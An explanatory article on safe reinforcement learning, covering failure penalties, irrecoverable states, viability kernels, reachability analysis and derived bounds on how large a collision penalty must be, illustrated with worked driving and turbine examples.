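# Penalties for Irrecoverable Events in Safe Reinforcement Learning

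## Why is a mistake that cannot be undone a special problem for a learning agent?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make a series of decisions by trying actions and receiving a numerical reward after each one. Engineers use it to train controllers for vehicles, walking robots and robot arms. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) defines the goal of safe reinforcement learning as maximising cumulative reward while satisfying safety constraints, both during training and after deployment. These constraints are hardest to satisfy when a mistake cannot be undone, because the agent learns from its mistakes and may not get a second attempt after such a mistake. The simplest remedy is a failure penalty, a large negative reward for the mistake. How well the penalty works depends on its size and timing, since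 an accident usually becomes unavoidable before it happens.

### The parts of a decision problem

In an example from *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022), an agent is driving a car towards a pedestrian in the road. Its possible *actions* are to press the accelerator, press the brake or do neither. The *state* is everything about the situation that affects what can happen next, here the car's speed and its distance from the pedestrian. The *reward* might be the number of metres the car travels in each step. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each state, or gives each action a probability. This setup is a Markov decision process if the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action.

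The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected *discounted return*,

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t ,$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the setting in all the experiments of Thomas and colleagues, a reward 100 steps away counts for a little over a third of its face value. The *value function* $V(s)$ gives the return that a policy can expect from state $s$ onwards. The *Q-function* $Q(s,a)$ gives the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy after that.

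An invented example shows why the Q-function matters. Suppose the car is travelling at 15 metres per second, 20 metres from a stationary pedestrian, and the agent chooses an action once a second. Each second, braking lowers the speed by 7.5 metres per second, and accelerating raises it by 3. If the agent brakes, the car covers 11.25 metres, and another second of braking stops it 5 metres short of the pedestrian. If the agent accelerates, the car covers 16.5 metres and is then 3.5 metres away at 18 metres per second. It has not hit the pedestrian and has earned the larger reward, but braking can no longer prevent the collision. Thomas and colleagues call such a state irrecoverable. Accelerating has the higher immediate reward, but the Q-function can still rank braking first if the collision lowers the return enough.

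Training usually runs in *episodes*, each of which goes from a starting state to some end, after which the environment resets. *Termination* is the end of an episode, whether the car has arrived or crashed. Mathematically, termination amounts to entering an *absorbing state*, one that the agent never leaves. An ordinary terminal state gives zero reward forever. Thomas and colleagues make collisions absorbing too, but with a negative reward at every step from then on. *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* (2021) also treats failure as a set of states in which the system stays forever and can no longer act. Suppose a designer wants the car to hurry and subtracts one point for every second on the road. If a collision merely ended the episode, with no further penalty, the deductions would stop, and the agent could get a higher total reward by crashing early.

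### What resets make possible

Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* that typical implementations of trial-and-error learning make thousands or millions of attempts, and that the standard framework assumes the agent can return to a starting state without effort after each one. Current episodic set-ups reset the environment every 100 to 1,000 steps, so the agent is on its own for a few seconds or minutes. For a real robot whose human helper steps in every few hours or days, they put the interval at 100,000 to 1,000,000 steps.

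A simulator can easily be reset after a collision, with the car back at its starting point and the pedestrian unhurt. Suppose an agent's experiments give it a one-in-a-thousand chance of a collision in each episode. With resets, it will have about ten collisions in 10,000 episodes and will complete them all. If the first collision ends training for good, its chance of completing even 1,000 episodes is about 37 per cent, and its chance of completing 10,000 is about 1 in 22,000.

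Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) describe the same problem in robotics in *Leave no Trace*. A bad policy can easily put the system into a state from which it can learn nothing more. For example, a car may collide at high speed, or a robot learning to clean glasses may break them. Even when the damage is slight, data collection stops until somebody sets things up again. Resets can also keep an agent practising. In one experiment, a simulated robot had to catch a ball in a cup, a task in which every move can be undone. An agent trained without resets never learned to catch the ball when it was below the cup, because once it had the ball, it earned the maximum reward by keeping it there and so stopped practising.

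A learning agent cannot avoid all bad actions because it does not yet know which ones are bad. To find out, it has to explore, which means trying actions that look worse than the best one it knows. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) observed that common exploration rules have no mechanism for avoiding danger. Epsilon-greedy picks a random action some of the time, and R-max treats whatever the agent has not tried as promising. They argued that more systematic exploration could be worse, since a bad plan pursued consistently may do more harm than random moves. For the car, a brief random touch on the accelerator may be harmless, but a sustained experiment with full throttle is dangerous.

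Thomas and colleagues note that model-free algorithms, which learn from experience without a model that predicts the next state, typically have to commit some safety violations before they can learn to avoid them. In the simplest of these algorithms, one collision teaches the agent little at first, because each update carries information back by only one step. The first crash lowers only the estimate for the state just before contact. The earlier decision to accelerate at 20 metres, which made the crash unavoidable, keeps its good score until further updates reach it. Replaying stored experience speeds this up, but only if the store already contains a collision.

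### Safety after training and safety during it

An agent can learn a policy that never fails without avoiding failures during training, and the reverse is also possible. A driving agent may crash ten thousand times in a simulator and end up with a faultless policy. If a human supervisor brakes in time to prevent every crash in training, the agent may still learn a policy that hits someone when it drives without the supervisor.

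Researchers differ in which of the two goals they pursue. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, aim for training-time safety, meaning few failures during learning. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, are stricter. They allow an agent to perform poorly while it learns, but require it to respect its safety limit in every episode. In some jobs the two goals merge. Sharma and colleagues distinguish a deployment setting, which scores only the policy that training produces, from a continuing setting, which scores everything the agent does over its lifetime. A household robot that learns in the home it cleans is in the continuing setting, so a vase it breaks while practising counts as much as one it breaks later.

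According to *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024), many benchmarks compare algorithms by the trained policy's return and its accumulated cost, a number that counts violations. Some add the cost rate, which is the sum of all costs in training divided by the number of steps. Eckel and colleagues propose a further measure based on the longest unbroken run of violations, because two agents with similar totals can behave quite differently. In their illustration, one agent spends eight consecutive steps in a forbidden zone and the other at most three. The measure suits violations that an agent can end by moving away. In their test environment, the agent can enter and leave the zone, and at the easiest level the simulator reverses the offending move. A collision with a pedestrian cannot be undone or ended by moving away, so a plain count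 of events is more useful for such cases.

The ranking of methods can depend on whether they are judged by return or by failures during training. Eisele and colleagues compared their method with three others on two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a moving cart and walking on two legs. An algorithm with no safety mechanism earned the highest returns on both. Their own method cut accumulated failures by at least a factor of 100 and had at most one failure per training run on the cart task, though the count began only after each method had received a first batch of experience. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) plots return in training, return in evaluation and cumulative violations separately. Its agents act through a safety filter, which checks each proposed action and replaces it if necessary. They had no violations during training with a valid filter,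 and some with an approximate, learned filter, though far fewer than the unfiltered agents.

Safety during learning is called *safe exploration*. Amodei and colleagues listed it among five practical research problems in AI safety, and defined it as ensuring that exploratory actions do not have "negative or irrecoverable consequences" that outweigh the long-term value of exploring. For example, an office-cleaning robot may experiment with mopping strategies but must not try a wet mop in an electrical socket. They called the problem arguably the most studied of the five, but argued that it needed more research because engineers usually relied on hard-coded rules, such as a routine that makes a robot helicopter climb whenever it comes too close to the ground. Such rules work when the possible disasters are few and the designer knows them all beforehand, which is unlikely for an agent that runs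 a power grid. Training in simulation reduces the problem, but some exploration in the real world will probably always be necessary.

### A penalty inside the reward, or a constraint beside it

A designer can state the wish to avoid collisions in two ways. One is to charge for them in the same currency as progress. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for the agents that serve as its points of comparison:

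$$r^{\text{pen}} = r^{\text{task}} - \lambda \cdot \mathbf{1}\{\text{the next state is outside the safe set}\} ,$$

where the last factor equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. The experiments used weights $\lambda$ of 1 and of 1,000. For a car that earns one point per metre, the first weight prices a violation at one metre of road and the second at a kilometre.

The other way is to leave the reward alone and add a separate limit. The agent maximises the expected return $J_r(\pi)$ of its policy $\pi$, subject to $J_c(\pi) \le d$, where $J_c$ is the expected total of a separate cost and $d$ is a budget. This is a constrained Markov decision process. Eckel and colleagues argue that it is often easier to write down than a penalty. For a heating system, a designer can make thermal comfort a constraint and low energy use the reward, without deciding how many kilowatt-hours a degree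 of discomfort is worth. Wendl and colleagues also see the separation as a safeguard, because an agent can no longer make up for harmful behaviour by collecting more reward. Under a penalty, enough extra metres can outweigh a collision unless the weight is high enough to rule that out.

Raising the weight also has drawbacks. *CSPO* (2026) considers a penalty on the amount by which the expected cost exceeds the budget. If the penalty is a smooth function, such as the square of the excess, the penalised problem generally matches the constrained one exactly only as the weight goes to infinity. Under further conditions, certain functions with a kink give an exact match at a finite weight. In practice, the weights tend to be large and to differ from problem to problem, which makes the learning signal noisier and can leave the agent overcautious.

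A constraint is not necessarily stricter than a penalty, because constraints usually limit an average. If a collision ends the trip and carries an undiscounted cost of 1, a budget of 0.01 allows a collision on one trip in a hundred. Eisele and colleagues consider limits in expectation insufficient for collision avoidance, where a single violation can be catastrophic. A designer can instead forbid the failure states. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) starts from such a prohibition and studies penalties as relaxations of it, so the two formulations are more closely related than their notation suggests.

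Neither form by itself makes training safe. The agent learns from a penalty only after incurring it, whether in the real environment or in a model or simulator, and a limit on the final policy doesn't restrict the policies used during training. Wendl and colleagues therefore apply the limit to the policy used in every episode.

### Other words for the same things

The literature draws on machine learning and control engineering, and its vocabulary is inconsistent, especially the word "safe". Eisele and colleagues would call the car travelling at 18 metres per second, 3.5 metres from the pedestrian, safe because it has not yet hit anybody, but "unviable". *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) would also place it in the "safe set", but outside the "feasible set". Thomas and colleagues would call it unsafe, because they apply that word to irrecoverable states as well as to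 collisions.

The *failure set* is the set of states that the designer has ruled out. It is also called the unsafe set or the failure region. "Constraint set" often means the opposite, the permitted region, as it does in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), which calls irrecoverable states "inevitable collision states". The *viability kernel* is the set of all states from which the agent can avoid failure forever. It is also called the maximal safe set, the largest feasible set and, in control theory, the maximal control invariant set. *A Forward Reachability Perspective on Control Barrier Functions and Discount Factors* (2023) describes it as the states that remain after removing the failure region's "backward reachable tube", the states from which failure is inevitable. In *Viability of Future Actions* (2025), the "viable set" instead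 contains the state-action pairs that keep the agent inside the kernel.

An irrecoverable event is also different from an irreversible one. An *irreversible transition* is a change the agent cannot undo, and it can be harmless. For example, a car that passes the pedestrian at walking pace on a one-way street cannot go back. A *trap* is a state or action that permanently lowers the reward the agent can obtain. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a robot arm that pushes an object beyond its own reach, which is irreversible and, if its reward depends on moving the object, also a trap. Eysenbach and colleagues use "irreversible" and "irrecoverable" interchangeably for states from which the agent cannot return to its start, so in their paper a puck that has slid out of reach counts as irrecoverable even though it endangers nobody.

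## When has a collision become unavoidable?

A state is irrecoverable if it lies outside the failure set but every possible sequence of actions from it leads to failure. Thomas and colleagues define this for a deterministic system, in which the state $s$ and the action $a$ fix the next state $T(s,a)$. Writing $F$ for the failure set, $s_0$ is irrecoverable if

$$s_0 \notin F \quad \text{and} \quad \forall\, a_0, a_1, a_2, \dots \;\; \exists\, t : \; s_t \in F, \qquad \text{where } s_{t+1} = T(s_t, a_t).$$

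A state is viable if at least one sequence of actions from it avoids $F$ forever, even if the agent's current policy would never choose that sequence. *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a network to predict whether one given controller will let a humanoid robot fall or collide. The paper labels the first state where the network predicts failure "non-recoverable", although a better controller might still recover from it.

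A designer can usually list the failure states but not the irrecoverable ones, because that takes knowledge of the system's dynamics. Thomas and colleagues also assume that failure follows within a fixed number of steps once a state is irrecoverable. This is always true if there are finitely many states, because a run that avoided failure for more steps than there are states would visit some state twice, and the agent could then repeat the loop and avoid failure forever. For a braking car, the limit is the time it needs to stop. The size of a sufficient penalty depends on this limit.

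### Where the idea comes from

Roboticists studied states that make a collision unavoidable before the term "irrecoverable" appeared in safe reinforcement learning. *Inevitable collision states* (Fraichard and Asama, 2004) defines an inevitable collision state as one from which the robot eventually hits an obstacle, no matter what trajectory it follows. The definition covers moving as well as fixed obstacles, so standing still is not always safe. For example, a car stalled on a level crossing is in an inevitable collision state if an approaching train can no longer stop in time.

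Steven LaValle's 2006 textbook on robot planning collects these states into a set, *The region of inevitable collision*:

$$X_{ric} = \{x(0) \in X \mid \text{for any } \tilde u \in \mathcal U_\infty,\ \exists\, t > 0 \text{ such that } x(t) \in X_{obs}\}.$$

Here $X_{obs}$ is the set of states in collision, and $\mathcal U_\infty$ contains all the ways of acting that never end the run. Without that restriction, a planner could technically avoid every collision by ending the run just before impact.

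Viability theory, a branch of mathematics, describes the same boundary from the other side. *Safe Value Functions* gives the viability kernel as

$$X_V = \{x \mid \exists\, u \;\; \forall\, t : \; \phi^u_x(t) \notin F\},$$

where $\phi^u_x(t)$ is the state that controller $u$ reaches from $x$ after time $t$. Once the agent leaves the kernel, it fails within finite time. Checking only that the next state is not a failure is therefore not enough, because the agent may arrive at a state where no action passes the check.

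In *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2008), Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues brought the distinction into reinforcement learning with four categories. They define a *fatal* transition as one whose reward falls below a threshold. A state is *supercritical* if no policy can guarantee that a fatal transition will never follow. It is *critical* if it is not supercritical but at least one available action is fatal or may lead to a supercritical state. Any other state is *safe*. The car travelling at 15 metres per second, 20 metres from the pedestrian, is in a critical state because braking would prevent a collision, while accelerating would make one unavoidable.

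Their test problem, a simplified gas turbine, has many states that look safe but are supercritical. Burning more fuel raises the reward, but the combustion chamber may start to hum, and heavy humming damages the turbine. At each step the controller can change the fuel level by 0.05, and the humming is then multiplied by roughly twice the new fuel level. At fuel 0.9 and humming 1, the reward is about 3.2, far above the fatal threshold of −1. Even if the controller cuts the fuel at every step, the humming grows by factors of 1.7, 1.6, 1.5 and so on. After six steps it reaches 8.9, and the reward has dropped to about −1.65. Cutting the fuel more slowly gives the humming more time to grow, so every policy from this state ends in a fatal transition.

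### The stopping distance

For a car driving straight at a wall, the boundary has a simple formula. A car that brakes from speed $v$ at a constant deceleration $a$ stops after $v/a$ seconds. Its average speed in that time is $v/2$, so it covers

$$d_{stop} = \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

LaValle's example is a vehicle travelling at 100 km/h (27.8 m/s), 2 metres from a large wall. With full braking at 8 m/s², it would need about 48 metres to stop, so it would hit the wall at about 98 km/h. To stop within 2 metres, it would have to be travelling at 20 km/h or less.

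| Speed | Irrecoverable zone in front of the wall | Time needed to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 4.3 m | 1.0 s |
| 50 km/h | 12 m | 1.7 s |
| 100 km/h | 48 m | 3.5 s |
| 130 km/h | 82 m | 4.5 s |

The zone in front of the wall where a collision is unavoidable grows with the square of the car's speed and vanishes at zero speed. It lies only on the side the car is approaching from, because a car driving away from the wall is safe from it at any speed. Halving the deceleration, as a slippery road might, doubles every distance in the table, and the agent may not know how slippery the road is.

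Steering can shrink the zone in which a collision is unavoidable. LaValle notes that a robot moving in a plane can swerve around small obstacles. Suppose a car has to move 1.5 metres sideways to clear one, and its tyres can accelerate it sideways at 8 m/s². The manoeuvre takes about 0.6 seconds, in which the car travels 17 metres at 100 km/h. At that speed, it can still swerve clear well after it is too close to stop. At 30 km/h, braking needs less room than swerving.

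A swerve that clears the obstacle can still send the car into a skid, as Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*. They therefore combine the distance to the obstacle and the car's lateral stability in one safety function, so that loss of control also counts as failure. Including skids in the failure set can only enlarge the irrecoverable region, because a swerve that ends in a skid no longer counts as an escape.

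The region of inevitable collision can also have a very different shape from the obstacles. LaValle imagines a small aeroplane that flies into a cave with a complicated network of corridors. If every route through them ends in a crash, the region includes all the empty air in the cave, as well as any state outside it from which the plane can no longer avoid entering.

### Computing the boundary

Most systems have no formula like the stopping distance. *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis* is a general method for computing the boundary, and it starts from a function $\ell(x)$ that measures the distance from state $x$ to the failure set. The distance is negative inside the set. For every way of acting, one records the smallest distance that occurs along the trajectory. The value of the state is the best of these minimum distances:

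$$V(x) = \sup_{u}\; \min_{0 \le t \le H} \ell(x_t),$$

where $H$ is the time horizon. As *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026) explains, a value of zero or more certifies that some control keeps the whole trajectory out of the failure set. If the value is negative, every control leads into it. A state with $\ell(x) \ge 0$ and $V(x) < 0$ is thus irrecoverable, since it has not failed yet but will. Some works reverse the signs. In Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, a positive value means that failure is unavoidable.

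The states with negative values form the *backward reachable tube*. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes it from the backward reachable set, which contains only the states that lead to failure at exactly the end of the horizon. Safety analysis requires the tube because a collision at any time within the horizon is a failure.

If time runs in steps, the value obeys a recursion:

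$$V(x) = \min\Big\{\ell(x),\; \max_a V\big(T(x,a)\big)\Big\}.$$

A state's value is the smaller of its own distance and the best value available one step later. The value is therefore the smallest distance reached when the best actions are taken, rather than a sum of rewards as in an ordinary value function. Hans and colleagues used the same form of recursion, with reward in place of distance, to learn a backup policy for the turbine.

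In a small invented example of the calculation, a car is separated from a wall by a gap of empty cells and moves at 1 to 4 cells per step. In each step it first changes its speed by −1, 0 or +1, with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 4, and then moves forward by the new speed. It fails if that move is longer than the gap. Every failure state has the value −1, and every other state starts with its current gap as its value. The recursion then updates the whole grid in repeated sweeps.

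In the first sweep, a car at speed 2 with no gap turns negative, because even after braking it has to move one cell. So do speed 3 with a gap of 0 or 1, and speed 4 with a gap of 0, 1 or 2. The second sweep adds the states from which the best action leads only to these: speed 3 with a gap of 2, and speed 4 with a gap of 3 or 4. The third sweep adds speed 4 with a gap of 5. A fourth sweep changes nothing, and the values are final:

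| Speed | Gap 0 | Gap 1 | Gap 2 | Gap 3 | Gap 4 | Gap 5 | Gap 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The ten negative entries are the irrecoverable states. Their number grows quadratically with speed, from 0 to 1, 3 and 6. The number of the sweep in which a state turns negative is also its time to failure in steps. At speed 4 with a gap of 5, for example, the car can delay the collision until the third step at the latest. A positive entry is the gap that remains after the hardest possible braking.

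An algorithm in *Beyond Basins of Attraction* (2018) finds the viability kernel without using distances. It starts with every state-action pair that does not fail immediately. It then deletes pairs that lead outside the surviving states, deletes states with no pairs left, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. On this grid it would remove the same ten states. The distances are still useful because, according to *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, the size of the value serves as a safety margin and its gradient gives the locally best evasive direction.

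### Why the cost explodes

The example has two state variables, and each further variable multiplies the number of grid points. With 100 points per variable, a car described by two position coordinates, a heading and a speed needs 100 million points. A pedestrian with two position coordinates and two velocity components adds four variables, for a total of $10^{16}$ points. At eight bytes each, the values alone would take up 80 million gigabytes. Ganai and colleagues report that engineers have used the grid method in practice on systems with at most six dimensions. The humanoid robot in the experiments of Chen and colleagues has 37 degrees of freedom.

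Some systems can be split into smaller parts. Bansal and colleagues describe how this approach was used to compute reachable sets for a ten-dimensional model of a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. Changing surroundings are a separate problem, because each solution applies only to one arrangement of obstacles. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* notes that a robot discovering its surroundings through its sensors would strictly need a new solution after every update.

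A coarse grid can also give wrong answers. According to *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025), existing algorithms for the viability kernel guarantee the right result only as the grid spacing approaches zero, so at any finite spacing they may classify an unsafe state as safe. The paper proposes a method that errs on the side of caution at every spacing.

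Testing a limited number of manoeuvres is another cautious approach. *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments* observes that one successful escape proves that a collision is not inevitable. If all the tested manoeuvres fail, an untested one may still work, so the check can raise false alarms but cannot miss an irrecoverable state. The proof holds only if the check accurately predicts how the robot and the obstacles will move.

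### Irrecoverable, irreversible, unsafe or a trap

The four terms often apply to the same accident but differ in meaning. "Unsafe" here means in the failure set. *A Learnable Safety Measure* (Heim, von Rohr and colleagues, 2019) has an example that separates "irrecoverable" from "irreversible". A spaceship hovers above a planet whose gravity is stronger near the ground. Its states run from 1, the highest, to 5, where it has crashed. In state 4 it has not crashed but can no longer avoid crashing, so this state is irrecoverable. From state 3 it can never climb back to state 1 or 2, so its descent was irreversible. But exactly one action in state 3 keeps it from falling further, so the state is viable.

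In a deterministic system, an agent cannot return from an irrecoverable state to a viable one without failing. If it could, it would have a way to avoid failure, so the original state would not be irrecoverable.

LaValle's example of a trap that is not irrecoverable is a car that cannot reverse and has driven into a dead-end alley. It can avoid a collision forever by stopping, but it will earn no further reward for distance. In an invented example of the opposite case, a racing car crosses the finish line at 100 km/h with a wall 2 metres beyond it. Its state is irrecoverable, but it is not a trap if the reward depends only on the finishing time, because the car has lost no reward it could still have earned.

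| Situation | Unsafe | Irrecoverable | Entered irreversibly | Trap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spaceship in state 3, with the same reward at every height | no | no | yes | no |
| Car in a dead-end alley, rewarded for distance | no | no | yes | yes |
| Racing car just past the finish line, with no penalty for a crash | no | yes | yes | no |
| Car on the wrong side of an empty road, which the designer has forbidden | yes | no | no | no |

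The last row depends on what happens after a violation. Thomas and colleagues list driving on the wrong side of the road as a possible safety violation, but on an empty road the driver can steer back. If the training environment ends the episode at the violation, the agent never gets the chance to steer back. For the racing car, a large enough failure penalty would turn the irrecoverable state into a trap and give the agent a reason to brake before the line.

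### Chance and other road users

All these definitions become ambiguous when the outcome also depends on chance or on other people. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h and a pedestrian is standing 10 metres ahead, 3 metres to the side of its lane. The car can hold its speed or brake, but it cannot stop within 10 metres. If the pedestrian stays put, there is no collision, so not every course of action ends in one. But the car may also have no course of action that guarantees avoiding a collision, because the pedestrian could step into the lane.

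The *worst-case* definition treats everything outside the agent's control as an opponent. A state counts as lost if the opponent can force a failure despite the best control. In *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2021), the viability kernel contains only states from which the agent can withstand the worst disturbance. Which states are lost therefore depends on what the opponent is allowed to do. For example, a pedestrian may be 3 metres from the lane when a car holding its speed is 0.7 seconds from passing that spot. If the pedestrian can only walk at 1.5 metres per second, they need 2 seconds to reach the lane, so the car's state is viable. If they can run at 5 metres per second, they get there in 0.6 seconds, and the same state is lost.

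Whether a collision is unavoidable also depends on who has to commit first. For example, the pedestrian may dodge left or right, and the car has to swerve to the other side. The car can always escape if it can wait to see the dodge, but it may choose wrongly if it has to choose first. Bansal and colleagues let the opponent respond to the agent's control at every instant, which gives guarantees that hold in the worst case. Jiang and colleagues call a state lost if one disturbance defeats every control, and safe if one control withstands every disturbance. They treat the two sets as complements, but the state in the pedestrian example is in neither.

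The *probability-threshold* definition asks how likely the agent is to survive. Doyen and De Lara (2010), in *Stochastic viability and dynamic programming*, define a kernel for a confidence level $\beta$:

$$\text{Viab}_\beta = \{x \mid \text{some policy satisfies } P(x_t \notin F \text{ for } t = 0, \dots, H) \ge \beta\}.$$

They compute the kernel by a backward recursion on the best achievable probability of survival. At the end of the horizon, this probability is 1 for a permitted state and 0 for a failure. At each earlier step, it is 0 if the state has already failed, and otherwise the highest expected value of the next step's probability under any action. If one pedestrian in a thousand runs into the road, the car's state belongs to the kernel for $\beta = 0.99$ but not to the kernel for $\beta = 0.9995$.

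A model in the same paper shows how much the definitions can differ. The state is −1, 0 or 1, and any other number is a failure. At every step the controller must add or subtract 1, and a random disturbance then adds 1, subtracts 1 or does nothing. From 1 or −1, the controller can always move to 0 and survive the step. From 0 it has to move to one side, and a disturbance in the same direction causes failure. The worst-case kernel is therefore empty over two or more steps, because in the worst case that disturbance always occurs. If a disturbance in each direction has a probability of 1 per cent, the risk under the best policy never exceeds 1 per cent per step. The chance of surviving ten steps is then at least 90 per cent from any of the three states, so all three belong to the kernel for $\beta = 0.9$.

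With a confidence level of 1, the threshold definition is close to the worst-case definition. The two agree if there are countably many possible courses of events and each has a positive probability. Hans and colleagues are similarly strict, since they call a state supercritical if no policy can *guarantee* safety. *Viability of Future Actions* requires that the agent can avoid failure "almost surely", meaning with probability 1. Under such definitions, an agent outside the kernel may still have an excellent chance of avoiding failure.

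Althoff and colleagues found that, under the strict definitions, the set of possible inevitable collision states in a crowd is often so large that a robot has to stop and wait in too many situations. They instead estimate the probability of a collision if the robot makes its best manoeuvre. A probability of 1 corresponds to the original inevitable collision state. Bautin, Martinez-Gomez and Fraichard also made the concept probabilistic in *Inevitable Collision States* (2010), because a robot can generally only estimate where obstacles will go.

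Althoff and colleagues also model people who step aside. Their estimated collision probability is never higher when people try to avoid the robot than when they ignore it. Whether a given position and speed exceeds a probability threshold can therefore depend on how much cooperation the designer assumes. The estimate is a lower bound because it counts only the person who poses the greatest risk in each time interval, so the true probability may be higher in a dense crowd.

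A threshold also needs a time horizon. In Doyen and De Lara's model, the chance of survival falls towards zero as the number of steps grows, so over an unlimited horizon the kernel is empty at every positive confidence level. The same is true for a car with a constant risk of collision per hour, however small. Eisele and colleagues therefore define their probabilistic viability kernel over a finite horizon.

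## How large must the penalty be?

A failure penalty is large enough if every action that keeps the agent viable has a higher Q-value than any action that makes failure unavoidable. The required size depends on how much reward the agent can collect before it fails and how much discounting shrinks the penalty over that time.

### A bound for deterministic systems

Thomas and colleagues derive a sufficient penalty for a deterministic system whose rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$. The failure states are absorbing and give a reward of $-C$ at every step. An action is safe if it leads to a viable state, and unsafe if it leads to an irrecoverable or failure state. After an unsafe action, failure follows within $H$ steps.

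The derivation compares the best possible result of an unsafe action with the worst possible result of a safe one. After an unsafe action, the agent can at best earn $r_{\max}$ for $H$ steps before it starts to pay $C$ forever:

$$\frac{1-\gamma^H}{1-\gamma}\,r_{\max} \;-\; \frac{\gamma^H}{1-\gamma}\,C.$$

The first term is the discounted reward before failure, and the second is the discounted penalty from then on.

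After a safe action, the agent is able to avoid failure forever. Even if it earns only $r_{\min}$ at every step, its return is $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$. The denominator $1-\gamma$ is common to both returns and cancels, so the safe action has the higher value if

$$r_{\min} > (1-\gamma^H)\,r_{\max} - \gamma^H C.$$

Solving for $C$ gives

$$C > \frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^H} - r_{\max}.$$

The paper defines $H$ as the time to failure from an irrecoverable state, but the sum starts one step earlier, with the unsafe action, so $H$ should strictly be the time to failure plus one. The correction is small in most cases. For rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, increasing $H$ from 10 to 11 raises the required $C$ from 0.106 to 0.117.

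Many designers charge the penalty once and end the episode. Paying $C$ at every step forever is equivalent to paying $C/(1-\gamma)$ once on entering the failure set, and the learning algorithm of Thomas and colleagues assigns failure states exactly this value. For rewards between 0 and 1, the bound gives the following penalties:

| Discount factor $\gamma$ | Steps to failure $H$ | Penalty per step $C$ | Equivalent one-off penalty |
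|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10 | 0.11 | 10.6 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1.73 | 173 |
| 0.999 | 100 | 0.11 | 105 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.87 | 18.7 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 37,600 | 376,000 |

In the first row, the agent can collect at most 9.56 discounted points before it fails. The penalty arrives after ten steps and counts for 0.904 of its face value, so it has to exceed 9.56/0.904, or about 10.6. In the last row, the agent can collect only slightly more, about 10 discounted points, but the penalty counts for less than 1/37,000 of its face value.

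The bound is conservative because it uses only the range of the rewards. In the example, the car is travelling at 15 metres per second, 20 metres from the pedestrian, and earns one point per metre with $\gamma = 0.99$. If it accelerates, it collects 16.5 points in the first step and 3.5 in the second before the collision, for a discounted total of 19.97. If it brakes to a stop, its discounted total is 14.96. The collision penalty is also discounted, since it comes two steps after the decision, so any one-off penalty above 5.1 makes braking the better choice. If the designer knows only that the car can earn between 0 and 30 points per step, the bound gives a penalty of 61.

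The level of the rewards matters as well as their spread. Suppose the designer subtracts one point from every reward, so that the range is −1 to 0. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $H = 10$, the required one-off penalty rises from 10.6 to 110.6. The extra 100 points are the discounted total of losing one point at every step forever, which the agent now avoids by crashing. A designer who gives a negative reward for every second on the road therefore needs a much larger collision penalty than one who gives a positive reward for every metre travelled.

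The number of steps to failure also depends on how often the controller acts. A car at 130 km/h takes about 4.5 seconds to stop, so once braking can no longer keep it from hitting a wall, it will crash within that time. This is 45 steps at 10 decisions per second and 450 at 100. With $\gamma$ fixed at 0.99, the one-off penalty rises from 57 to about 9,100 times the largest reward per step. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.999 along with the decision rate avoids most of this increase, because the agent then looks the same number of seconds ahead as before.

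### A finite threshold

*Safe Value Functions* proves a more general result about one-off penalties. It compares two problems. In the constrained problem, only controllers that never fail from a viable state are allowed, and the designer wants the one with the highest return. In the penalised problem, every controller is allowed, but reaching the failure set costs $p$. Suppose that failure follows within a time $T_f$ from every state outside the viability kernel. Then there is a finite threshold $p^*$ such that, for every $p > p^*$, all optimal controllers of the penalised problem are safe and also optimal for the constrained one. In discrete time, the threshold is

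$$p^* = \frac{1}{\gamma^{T_f}}\left[R_U\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T_f+1}}{1-\gamma} + \frac{R_{out}-R_{in}}{\gamma} - V_{\min}\right].$$

$R_U$ is the highest reward available outside the kernel, and $V_{\min}$ is the lowest value of any viable state under the best safe controller. $R_{in}$ is the lowest reward for an action that keeps the agent inside the kernel, and $R_{out}$ is the highest reward for any other action. If the designer knows only that rewards lie between 0 and 1, this threshold is one point higher than the corrected bound of Thomas and colleagues, because it also includes a reward in the failure state.

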